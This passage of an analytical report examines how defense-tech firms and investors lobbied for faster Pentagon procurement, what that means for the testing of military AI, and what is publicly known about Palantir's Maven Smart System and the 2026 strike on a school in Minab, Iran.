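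*Demonstrating the Future of War*, a summary of Vanderborght and Nadibaidze's research on Anduril and Palantir, includes Luckey's talk among its examples. The researchers study what they call virtual demonstrations, the slick, digitally made videos in which companies present their products in imaginary wars. They argue that the videos not only advertise products but also present the companies as experts on future war whom governments should listen to. According to the researchers, the companies do this by making AI-driven warfare look like the only way for Western armies to win, and by presenting it as a moral duty on the grounds that authoritarian states will otherwise lead. Luckey said in his talk that such regimes "won't be concerned with our ethical norms."

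The researchers also noted that the videos show no civilians or destroyed homes, and that the software's advice is quick and clean. For testing, the more important omission is failure, since nothing goes wrong in an animation unless the animator wants it to. Nobody jams the drones, and no operator presses the wrong button on the dock. Viewers may come away with a strong impression of how well Lattice works, though the videos contain no evidence about it.

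The effect of this on what governments buy is less clear. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze point to the companies' apparent success with governments in the United States and Europe, but those governments would have sought drones anyway because of the war in Ukraine. Their analysis examines what the companies' videos claim and doesn't trace any purchase to a video. Officers who have seen many sales pitches may discount them all. The effect could be stronger on people with less experience of weapons, such as members of Congress, investors and TED audiences, who also have some influence over the companies' funding.

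Anduril has recently tried showing its failures too. In November 2025, Luckey asked his followers on X whether the company should share more from behind the scenes. Two days later, after unveiling a new hovering drone called Omen, the company posted a video of it crashing into the dirt, with the caption "developmental learnings." The video was more candid than most arms advertising, but it showed a single crash, chosen by the company, of a drone it had just announced. That same month, Reuters had to rely on an Air Force document for the news about Altius.

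## The industry campaign for faster buying, 2018–2026

Between 2018 and 2026, technology executives and their investors argued in manifestos, in testimony and on advisory boards that the Pentagon bought software and weapons too slowly to keep up with China. In 2025 the government adopted much of what they wanted. The campaign was mostly about contracts, budgets and paperwork, and its main texts contain very little about testing. But the way the military buys an AI system affects how much anyone outside the vendor knows about the system before troops use it.

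### A commission that drafted laws

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense law for fiscal 2019. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress and the executive branch nominated the commission's 15 members. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and the other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) noted that such members had an economic interest in the subject, since their companies competed for Pentagon contracts like JEDI, a $10 billion cloud-computing project.

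The commission published its 756-page final report in March 2021. It wanted the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and warned that, without action, the country would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade, as Marine Corps Times (2021) reported. FedScoop described the danger of adopting AI too slowly as a constant theme. The commission also recommended $40 billion in federal spending on AI.

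NSCAI also took testing seriously. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its final report, said that the Pentagon's traditional testing could not show whether AI would perform as intended, and that "an entirely new type" was needed. It called for continuous testing, better test ranges, more research on how to test AI, and government standards for measuring it. It also called for a full-time senior official for responsible AI in each armed service and national security agency. The commission reasoned that if AI systems often fail, commanders won't adopt them and Congress won't fund them. Unlike much of what came later, the report didn't treat testing as an obstacle to speed.

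Schmidt's staff wrote bills, while most advisory commissions only publish recommendations and hope that somebody in Congress turns them into legislation. In September 2021 he said his team had thought of producing "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass." According to Eamon Javers's CNBC investigation (2022), reposted by Newsio, Congress put some sections of the commission's text into federal law word for word. Schmidt had found this sort of thing shocking in 2010, when he told a conference that Americans didn't realize how much lobbyists wrote the laws. He answered, "But we don't write the laws," when the interviewer suggested that Google was a powerful incumbent too.

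Sources disagree on how many of the commission's proposals became law. The commission counted more than 19 in the defense law for fiscal 2021, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). Toh and Ayoub put the number at more than 100 for all of 2021. The newsletter *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) says the recommendations were enshrined in "over 190 laws" that year, which must be an error, because Congress didn't pass that many laws in total in 2021. Even a correct count would be a poor measure of influence, since a reporting requirement counts as much as a new program. One provision, which ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* summarizes, only requires the defense secretary to report each year on the commission's recommendations.

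Schmidt invested in AI companies throughout his time as chairman. Five months after his appointment, he put money into Beacon, a startup that uses AI to manage freight. Javers counted more than 50 such investments in that period by Schmidt and entities connected to him. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) pointed to two companies that his venture capital firm had backed. The Air Force had selected Rebellion Defense for contracts worth up to $950 million, and Duality Technologies won contracts from the Pentagon's advanced research agency while Schmidt was still chairman.

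Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had given "full compliance on everything," and people close to him said he had disclosed the investments to the government in a confidential filing. Javers found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rule. Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, agreed that the investments were legal but still called them a conflict of interest. The reply is a good answer to the charge of lawbreaking, but it doesn't help a member of Congress who voted for the commission's text without knowing what its chairman owned. Schmidt's disclosure ran to 38 pages, and the government withheld all of it from freedom of information requesters, according to the privacy group EPIC.

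Some of the criticism goes too far. A freight startup had little to gain from Pentagon policy, and Rebellion could receive up to $950 million but had not been paid that amount. There is no evidence that the commission changed a recommendation to suit one of Schmidt's companies. He stood to gain from a general rise in federal AI spending, but so did most of the people qualified to sit on such a commission, which is a reason to publish members' holdings rather than exclude the experts.

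### Three texts

The later campaign is easiest to follow through three texts, by Palantir, Anduril and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Palantir's Shyam Sankar published *The Defense Reformation* on October 31, 2024, and attached it to his Senate testimony the following January. Sankar (2025) argues that the Pentagon's main problem is that it is a monopsony, the only buyer in its market, and that companies that could sell elsewhere got tired of its rules and left. He writes that firms specializing in defense received 6 percent of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell, because companies such as Chrysler and Ford made weapons alongside their ordinary products, and that the specialists now receive 86 percent. Many work under cost-plus contracts, in which the government repays a company's costs and adds a fee, so the company has little reason to hurry or save money.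 Sankar's best example is SpaceX, which spent $400 million developing a rocket that NASA had expected to cost $4 billion.

He also thinks detailed requirements are a mistake, because the problem has changed by the time officials approve a description of what the military needs. He would rather have several programs compete to solve the same problem, even if that looks wasteful. This is a strong argument about software. Nobody in 2021 could have written a sensible requirement for what language models can do now, and software costs little to try and discard.

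Sankar's argument is weaker on who should judge the finished product, and none of his 18 theses is about testing. He wants the same people to set requirements and deliver the product, and he cites Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's nuclear submarine force and wrote many of the safety standards he enforced. But Rickover worked for the government and answered for what happened to the crews. If a company writes the standard and then sells a product that meets it, no one in government both sets the standard and answers for the results, as Rickover did.

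Several of them would help Palantir directly. He calls a 1994 law that favors commercial products "the most violated law in the land", and Palantir sued the government under it in 2016 to win Army work. He also dismisses the worry that companies might switch off their software in wartime as "fearmongering", because a contract can forbid it. Contracts can do this, but the White House apparently didn't think existing ones were enough, since it ordered agencies in 2026 to secure such protection.

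In *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens (2022) summarized the company's 7,000-word mission document. He wrote that established defense firms spend 1 to 4 percent of their revenue on their own research, compared with 10 to 20 percent at big technology companies. He also quoted a Pentagon official's 2018 estimate that the United States took 16 years to turn an idea into a working capability, while China took under seven. Anduril's solution is to develop products with investors' money and sell them finished. In the full document, Anduril blames the budgeting system that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in the early 1960s, according to Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022). Brian Schimpf (2023), the company's chief executive, made the same case to a House committee.

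Anduril's best argument is that when it pays to develop a drone itself, its investors lose the money if the program fails, whereas under a cost-plus contract taxpayers do. Anduril has also argued that a war with China would depend on who could keep producing weapons. In testimony published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the company said America might be ready for the first day but was "utterly unprepared for day 30". That is a good reason to build factories but a less obvious reason to test weapons less, because a fault in a mass-produced drone is repeated in thousands of others.

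Stephens comes closer than Sankar to discussing testing. He wants defense companies to work the way software companies do, with "deployment and iteration" as part of development, which means some of the testing will happen after the military has the product. This is fine for a map display. But when software proposes targets, errors in the early versions harm soldiers and nearby civilians, not Anduril's investors.

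Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, has put more than $1 billion into defense technology, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen was an early investor in Anduril. In September 2025 Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025), in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform*, compared the Pentagon's buying system to Soviet central planning and announced a campaign to change that year's defense law. They had five requests:

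- The Pentagon should buy commercial products unless it can document a need for something else.
- One official should manage a whole group of related programs and be able to move money between them.
- Buyers should give less weight to a company's past government work.
- More companies should count as "nontraditional" contractors, which are exempt from many rules.
- The Pentagon should reward its buyers for speed and new approaches.

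In *Dynamic Tech Defense Reform*, a one-page summary for Congress, a16z asked that buyers consider only negative ratings of a company's past work. The request addresses a real problem, because new companies need a record to win contracts but can only build one by winning them. However, a company that had delivered 50 working systems would then look the same as one that had never delivered anything, whose lack of failures is not evidence of quality.

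### What an OT agreement leaves out

If the Army bought the software for spotting missile launchers under an ordinary contract, it would publish a requirement and the criteria for judging bids. Any qualified company could compete, and a loser who thought the Army had broken its own rules could file a protest. The winner might have to follow special accounting rules and, if there wasn't enough competition to keep the price down, certify its costs.

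With an OT agreement, the Army can describe a problem, hear pitches, choose two companies to build prototypes and negotiate terms with each. If one prototype succeeds, the Army can give that company a production deal without another competition.

Using an OT agreement removes several checks. The main laws on competition and contract disputes don't apply, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that it is unclear how far a losing company can challenge an award in court. The company doesn't have to certify its costs. The public can't look up the agreement in the usual federal spending database, and the Pentagon doesn't publish the yearly list that Congress receives. These checks don't test safety, but a rival protesting an award has a strong reason to point out if the winner's software doesn't work, and fewer rivals have a right to be heard under an OT agreement.

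Much then depends on what counts as a successful prototype. The program office, which usually wants the product, helps negotiate that definition. Officials had not settled what would count as success for the Army's headset, which the Army bought through an other transaction (OT) agreement.

The method spread within the Pentagon largely through the Defense Innovation Unit. Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist there, noticed the short passage in the 2016 defense law that allowed production deals and worked out how to use it. The number of agreements rose from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, and yearly spending rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Production deals that followed a prototype accounted for only $2.2 billion of the 2024 total, or about 12 percent. The rest went to other OT work, such as prototypes. Critics describe OT agreements mainly as a way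 to skip competition for huge production orders, a use that is growing but not yet typical.

Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon buying under President Obama, encouraged OT agreements in some cases but also called them a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. It is hard to find out how often that happens. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2021 and 2022 that the department didn't know how many of these agreements it had, and GAO still found problems with the data in September 2025.

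### What counts as commercial

The second exemption is for contracts below a set price. The 1962 law on certified cost data originally covered contracts above $100,000. Congress repeatedly raised the threshold, which reached $10 million in 2025. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase, because $100,000 in 1962 is worth roughly $1 million today. A high threshold also makes the law easier to avoid. A company with a $12 million order can ask for two orders of $6 million and avoid certifying its costs. Toh and Ayoub report that TransDigm, which sells spare parts, stayed under the limit on 95 percent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profit.

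Commercial products are exempt at any price, on the theory that a seller's other customers keep its prices fair. In the 1990s Congress widened the definition to cover products "of a type" that the public buys, even if the military is the main customer. After the Chinook helicopter's engine became a commercial item, Honeywell doubled the price.

Companies reply that the paperwork keeps startups out, which is probably true of a firm with 30 employees and no accountants who know the rules. The law firm Steptoe notes in *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process* that commercial companies lead in 11 of the 14 technologies the Pentagon considers critical. If the government can't buy from them, it will get worse products.

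The exemption affects safety indirectly. A buyer of ordinary office software can reasonably assume that millions of people have already found its worst faults. The same label doesn't justify that assumption for Palantir's Maven Smart System, or for drone boats the Navy bought from Anduril, because no civilian customer uses them to choose targets or carry weapons.

### Requests and decisions

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, made proposals similar to the companies' in January 2025, before the new administration took office (*Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation*, 2025). Schmidt had chaired the board years earlier. The table compares the main requests with what the government did.

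| Request | Who asked, and when | Decision | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use OT agreements more | Schmidt, 2018 and 2019; Sankar, 2023 | OT agreements become one of two default methods for buying software | March 2025 |
| Prefer commercial products | Sankar, October 2024 | Executive orders favor commercial products and cut buying rules | April 2025 |
| Stop writing detailed requirements | Stephens, June 2022; Sankar, October 2024 | The Pentagon starts to close the old joint requirements process | August 2025 |
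| Manage programs in groups | Defense Innovation Board, January 2025; a16z, September 2025 | New acquisition strategy creates portfolio executives | November 2025 |
| Relax cost rules for more companies | a16z, September 2025 | Congress raises the threshold for certified cost data to $10 million | December 2025 |
| Require commercial buying by law | a16z, September 2025 | Congress leaves it out of the defense law | December 2025 |
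| Adopt AI across the military quickly | NSCAI, March 2021 | New Pentagon AI strategy puts speed first | January 2026 |

The requests closely match sections of the House and Senate defense bills, but this doesn't show that the announced campaign led to those sections. The a16z summary lists each request beside numbered sections of the bills, so those sections already existed when the firm announced its campaign on September 15. The firm may have helped write them earlier, or it may have read the bills and endorsed what it liked.

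President Trump signed the defense law on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. In its scorecard, *Defense Acquisition Reform*, a16z praised most of the results but complained that Congress had dropped the Senate bill's requirement to buy commercial products and had not done enough to widen the "nontraditional" category. Congress did let companies cite commercial use and testing as evidence of past performance, which is a more sensible answer to the startup's problem than counting only failures.

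### Lobbying and revenue

The newer companies spend less on lobbying than the primes, but much more in proportion to their size. Toh and Ayoub give the lobbying and revenue figures below. The last column is lobbying spending divided by revenue.

| Company | Lobbying, 2025 | Defense contract revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | $76 billion | $0.15 |
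| RTX | $10.6 million | $35 billion | $0.30 |
| Palantir | $4.4 million | $903 million | $4.87 |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | $912 million | $1.86 |

By this measure, Palantir lobbies about 32 times as hard as Lockheed. The comparison is rough because the lobbying totals aren't limited to defense and Palantir also sells to civilian agencies and businesses. But it fits the companies' situations, since Lockheed is defending existing programs with factories in many congressional districts, while Palantir and Anduril want rules that will bring them future work.

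The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted only defense-related lobbying by nine AI companies and found that it had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The nine companies and their employees also gave about 60 percent more in 2024 than in 2022 to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy. The Pentagon set aside more than $5.8 billion for work with the nine in the last fiscal year. But the Bulletin chose companies that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office, or that owned a large stake in a company that had. Companies chosen this way will nearly always show growth, so these figures are better evidence about successful companies than about AI companies in general.

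Growth figures need similar care. Toh and Ayoub report that Anduril's defense revenue grew by a median of 143 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, and Palantir's by 54 percent. The steady annual rates that would produce each company's overall growth are lower, though still extraordinary. Anduril's revenue rose from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, or about 80 percent a year. Palantir's rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, or about 34 percent a year.

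The largest contract values in the news are often maximums. In 2025 the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, but it doesn't have to spend that much. The agreement also fits poorly with Sankar's case for competition, as does the consortium that Palantir and Anduril announced in December 2024. Companies can believe in competition and still prefer to avoid it themselves. C4ISRNET reported on the consortium in the same week that Warren and a Republican senator, Eric Schmitt, introduced a bill to require open competition for large AI programs.

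### From the companies into the Pentagon

In June 2025 the Army made Sankar and three other technology executives, from Meta, OpenAI and the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab, lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They advise the Army on AI strategy and on how soldiers can use the technology. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts. That rules out the most obvious kind of conflict of interest, but an adviser explaining what battlefield software should do will naturally describe something like the software he knows best, which in Sankar's case is a product the Army already buys.

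Other appointments carry more power. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, which labels data for the military. David Sacks, an investor in defense technology, became the White House's adviser on AI. Andreessen advised the incoming administration on candidates for defense and intelligence posts. In the summer of 2026, he and Theo Wold, a Palantir executive, joined the Defense Policy Board.

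Sankar received his commission after the March order on software and the April executive orders, and Michael Obadal moved from Anduril to the Army's leadership in September, so neither appointment can explain those earlier decisions. Andreessen's advice on candidates came before all of them. If it mattered, it probably did so by filling posts with people who already agreed with him and didn't need lobbying.

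### Would the reforms have come anyway?

Officials had wanted faster buying for decades. Donald Rumsfeld complained about burdensome rules in 2001, and Hegseth mentioned Rumsfeld's effort in his speech on reform, according to Shield Capital's *A New Dawn of Defense Acquisition*. In 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford University to ask technology companies for help, and he set up what became the Defense Innovation Unit. His deputy, Robert Work, pushed for more AI and automation in the military and later became vice chair of Schmidt's commission. Under the Biden administration, the unit's director, Doug Beck, said the Pentagon should announce which areas it would buy in and let companies design the products, as Defense One's *Are AI defense firms about to eat the Pentagon?* reported.

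Congress also had its own plans for reform. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, had written a reform report and a bill, the FORGED Act, before Sankar testified to the committee in January 2025, and Sankar opened by praising both. Events abroad gave further reasons to buy faster. Commercial satellites, targeting software and drones proved useful in a large war in Ukraine, and China was building transport ships suited to an invasion of Taiwan. Shield Capital invests in defense companies, so it has reasons to welcome the evidence from Ukraine, but that evidence is hard to deny.

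Some version of the 2025 reforms would probably have come without the campaign, and officials are hard to separate from industry. Schmidt recommended OT agreements in 2019 as chairman of the Pentagon's own advisory board. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, called for a faster requirements process and later launched an effort on military software. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Software is eating the DoD*, the partners in that effort included dozens of defense executives, several of them funded by Andreessen Horowitz. In September 2025, Senator Tim Sheehy and an Andreessen Horowitz partner co-signed an article supporting the firm's proposals (Sheehy and Boyle 2025). An idea could have gone back and forth between companies and government several times before a reform reached a vote.

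The best evidence of influence comes from the NSCAI, because Congress copied its wording. But Congress had created the commission and asked for its advice, and a majority had to vote for the text. The rest of the campaign lacks evidence of that kind. For 2025, the evidence is mostly that companies asked for changes and then got them. Companies probably affected the details of the changes more than their overall direction. A defense secretary who wants faster buying won't necessarily think to count commercial use as past performance, or care how the law defines a "nontraditional" contractor. Investors care about these details, and they had the staff to follow 22 numbered sections through two bills.

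The campaign continued in April 2026, when Palantir posted a 22-point summary of a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, which says that Silicon Valley owes the country a "moral debt". Fortune (2026) counted 32 million views. There is no sign yet that the post led to any decision.

### Faster buying and weaker checks

Most of the reforms in the table changed how the Pentagon chooses and pays companies, and none repealed the law on operational testing or Directive 3000.09. A startup can get its contract in three months instead of two years and still face a hard test. Sankar, Stephens and Andreessen Horowitz also did not ask in their main texts for the cuts that Hegseth made to DOT&E in May 2025. Critics therefore overstate their case when they present the whole program as an attack on safety.

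A few passages do affect safety. One is in the November 2025 acquisition reform, which lets portfolio executives make "prudent cost, schedule, and performance trades that prioritize time-to-field". RealClearWire's *Building the Arsenal of Freedom Can No Longer Wait* (2025) welcomes this as permission to accept an "85 percent solution". A truck or radio that does most of what the Army wanted may be much better than nothing. But suppose the Army wanted the launcher tool to be right about 90 percent of the vehicles it flags, and it is right about only 75 percent. Out of every 60 vehicles flagged, 15 would be wrong instead of six. An executive could reasonably accept that if officers check every flag with another sensor, but accepting it would be reckless if they don't. The word "prudent" doesn't distinguish between these cases unless someone specifies what performance is missing.

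Responsible Statecraft's *Tech bros go to Washington* also lists an emphasis on speed over testing among the longtime industry goals in Trump's early executive orders. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is much more explicit. In it Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he listed testing and certification among the obstacles to fast adoption. The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual has no procedures for generative AI, so it isn't clear what a tester would do with the 30 days. (The strategy also called for models free of vendors' usage limits, the issue at the center of Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon.)

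Schmidt's commission had also wanted faster buying, but it had asked for new test methods, more money to develop them and senior officials to insist on them. The Pentagon adopted some of these measures, including the 2024 manual's provision of separate data for independent testers. In 2025, it cut the staff of its independent testing office while speeding up purchases. Companies didn't need to ask for this cut, since vendors had spent years explaining the harm caused by delays and far fewer people were paid to explain what testing finds.

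Congress may restore some accountability. According to War on the Rocks, the House's defense bill for fiscal 2027 contains most of the new provisions industry wants, while the Senate's version adds accountability measures for the reforms already passed. These include reports to Congress and limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

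## Project Maven, from Google's withdrawal to the Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts keep up with drone video. Nine years later, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a single day. On the same day, an American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. This may well be true, but the officials who could confirm it have published nothing.

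### Google's contract and the 2018 protest

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up a small team to apply commercial image recognition to drone footage. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones had filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The team's software drew boxes around things that looked like vehicles or people, and an analyst decided whether they mattered.

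Google supplied some of the image recognition. The company said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". Many employees weren't reassured, because an analyst who can follow a truck more easily can also help a drone crew hit it. In the spring of 2018 several thousand of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June managers told staff that Google would let the contract expire the following year. The company also published AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work.

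The protest changed what Google would sell, but Maven continued. Palantir stepped in soon afterward and has been the program's main industry partner ever since. The controversy may have influenced the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, since the Pentagon's advisory board started work on them in 2018, but nothing in them would have stopped Maven.

Palantir's leaders also used the withdrawal in their public arguments. Peter Thiel, a co-founder, attacked Google in 2019 for dropping a Pentagon contract while doing AI research in China. Alex Karp, the chief executive, wrote that elected officials, rather than technology executives, should decide how the government uses software. Karp's point is serious, since voters can't remove a technology executive as they can a president. The principle also serves Palantir's commercial interests, because the company sells software to the government.

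Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025. Employees had won the ban less than seven years earlier, but it was a company policy that Google could repeal on its own. Two Google executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. CSIS reports that by 2026 Google had agreed to provide its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

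### From data to a strike

The Maven Smart System puts many kinds of information on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 data sources in 2024. Image recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and mark possible targets with a yellow box. When an officer selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using constraints such as time, distance and fuel. The officer can then choose a weapon, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven also uses language models to answer questions about documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. At the time of the Iran war, it used Anthropic's Claude.

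Palantir makes the interface and connects the parts, but Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Raytheon and others have also worked on the system, according to the technology news site The Stack.

People can intervene at several points. An analyst can confirm or reject the label on a yellow box, and an officer has to pick the target and order the strike. But the number of steps depends on how the customer sets up the software. Palantir representatives told Janes, a defense publisher, in May 2026 that parts of the process can run automatically, so that a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. Palantir's UK defense lead said a human stays in the loop and described the system as "adaptable" to what the military requires.

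Planners can take a fixed target, such as a naval base, from a Defense Intelligence Agency database instead of starting from a yellow box. The database records what the agency believes each site to be. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old records against newer imagery, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer.

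Even perfect image recognition wouldn't correct a database that lists a school as a naval base, unless someone had asked the software to compare the imagery with the database. The usual criticism of Maven is that it misidentifies objects. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed the software identifying objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The models have probably improved since then.

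### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for contrary evidence, or in spite of it. The Patriot crews of 2003, who had learned to trust their system, showed this bias. The bias doesn't come from laziness or stupidity, and a good system can make it worse.

Suppose that one in 200 of the software's proposals is badly wrong, and that an officer reviews 50 of them in a shift. The chance that all 50 are sound is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. So on most shifts a careful officer finds nothing wrong, and a careless one gets the same results and finishes sooner. Over 1,000 proposals there would still be about five bad ones. (These numbers are invented, since nobody has published the real error rate.)

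Time pressure adds to the problem. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though people could have had longer to think about each target because many worked in parallel and planners had chosen many of the sites long before. If a proper check takes an hour, 125 people could check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift. Whether approval is meaningful therefore depends a lot on how many people are checking.

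Maven's most quoted success is a reduction in the number of people needed for targeting. An assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analyzing it. If that was true of the Iraq cell, its members together spent as much time on analysis as about 60 people would working on it full time. Even if Maven does all the gathering, 20 people have only about a third as much time for analysis as the Iraq cell had.

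Cukor's percentages are rough and weren't about that cell, so the result is only a reason for doubt. Still, the exercise result CSIS quotes doesn't include an error rate, yet CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said the person pressing it often lacks the information or the time to challenge the software.

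The best reply is that faster software could give officers more time to check targets. If a machine collects the data in a minute, an analyst can spend the rest of the hour checking whether the record identifies the building correctly. Commanders must choose whether to use the saved time for checks or for more strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries now use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

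### Palantir's case for Maven

Palantir has sold Maven mainly on speed. In 2023 it published a demonstration video in which an analyst asks an AI assistant about a battlefield and turns its suggestions into a plan. CSIS notes that the features shown were still planned. The company later cited actual use, saying the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years. Press reports put the total above 20,000 in May 2025, the same month the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion.

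The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. On March 9, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a continuing line in the defense budget. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in fiscal 2027.

Palantir's executives presented the war as proof of their earlier claims. In remarks published on March 12, Karp said that America could now target "more precisely, more accurately, more quickly" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO*, 2026). Shyam Sankar predicted that people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation "really driven, enhanced" by AI (Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?*, 2026). On television, he said that carrying out 2,000 strikes in 48 hours required sophisticated technology and excellent service members (Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling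 rapid battlefield planning*).

The pace of strikes did increase, though estimates of Maven's contribution vary widely. Sankar told Fox that the United States carried out more than twice as many strikes a day as in earlier wars of this scale. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Neither gives the baseline, and the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are nearby.

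Precision is harder to judge, because the number of targets struck doesn't show how many were the right ones. The pace of the strikes didn't bring a quick victory either. The United States had struck about 13,000 targets after a month, and in July the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in late November.

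Maven would probably have become a program of record without any of these interviews. Every military service was already using it, and Feinberg justified the decision in his memo by citing the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors and weapons in one network. The timing is more troubling because Feinberg made this long-term commitment nine days after the strike on the school, before the public knew who had fired the missile and while Pentagon investigators were still asking whether AI had helped cause one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians since 1988.

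### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but it was clearly separate from the base by the time of the attack. The school had separate entrances by early 2016, and publicly available Google Earth imagery showed a play area by 2017, according to Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

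American responsibility is also well established. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but on March 11 two officials told reporters that a preliminary military investigation had found that the United States carried out the strike (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*, 2026). In July the Associated Press reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, though the military had known almost immediately that something had hit the school's site (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

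The death toll remains disputed. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults.

The causes are less certain, because almost all the information about them comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished investigation. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarizes the fullest account, which Bloomberg published in September. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. The officials also blamed a compressed schedule and heavy reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists similar causes.

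Two other news reports give details that are hard to reconcile. The Los Angeles Times, as summarized by The Decoder, reported that officers missed an analyst's note about the site because the military's computer systems weren't connected. CNN's sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", people ignored repeated warnings, built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). Both accounts could be right if the note described changes at the site and the warnings were only about the record's age.

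It isn't publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed it after a planner took it from an old list. It's also unclear whether the platform with the warnings was Maven. The phrase "reliance on AI" could mean either that software picked the target or that officers trusted neatly presented information without asking how old it was.

The rush is also hard to explain because the building had been there for years and someone could have checked it in January, whereas a truck-mounted launcher may drive away in minutes. *Old intelligence and AI?*, an article from The Independent reprinted by Newswav, reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, which may be why nobody checked. If so, the people checking targets were under pressure well before the first missile.

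### "No evidence"

Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault, reported by Outlook India, could be true in two quite different ways.

Suppose Maven displayed a warning that the record was years old, and an officer dismissed it to keep to the schedule. The software would have done its job. Suppose instead that Maven imported the old record without the analyst's note because nobody had connected Maven to the system where the note was stored. An engineer could still say that the software had worked as designed, but the main reason to buy Maven is that it brings scattered information together on one screen. CSIS's description of the system includes showing officers where civilians are. An officer who had heard the sales pitch might reasonably have assumed that any known school would be on the map.

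The absence of public evidence that Maven was at fault also shows little while the investigation is secret, because proof either way would be in the unreleased files. Palantir may know more than it has said, but it hasn't explained what it examined.

No public document lists the relevant records. From the way targeting works, an investigator would want at least these:

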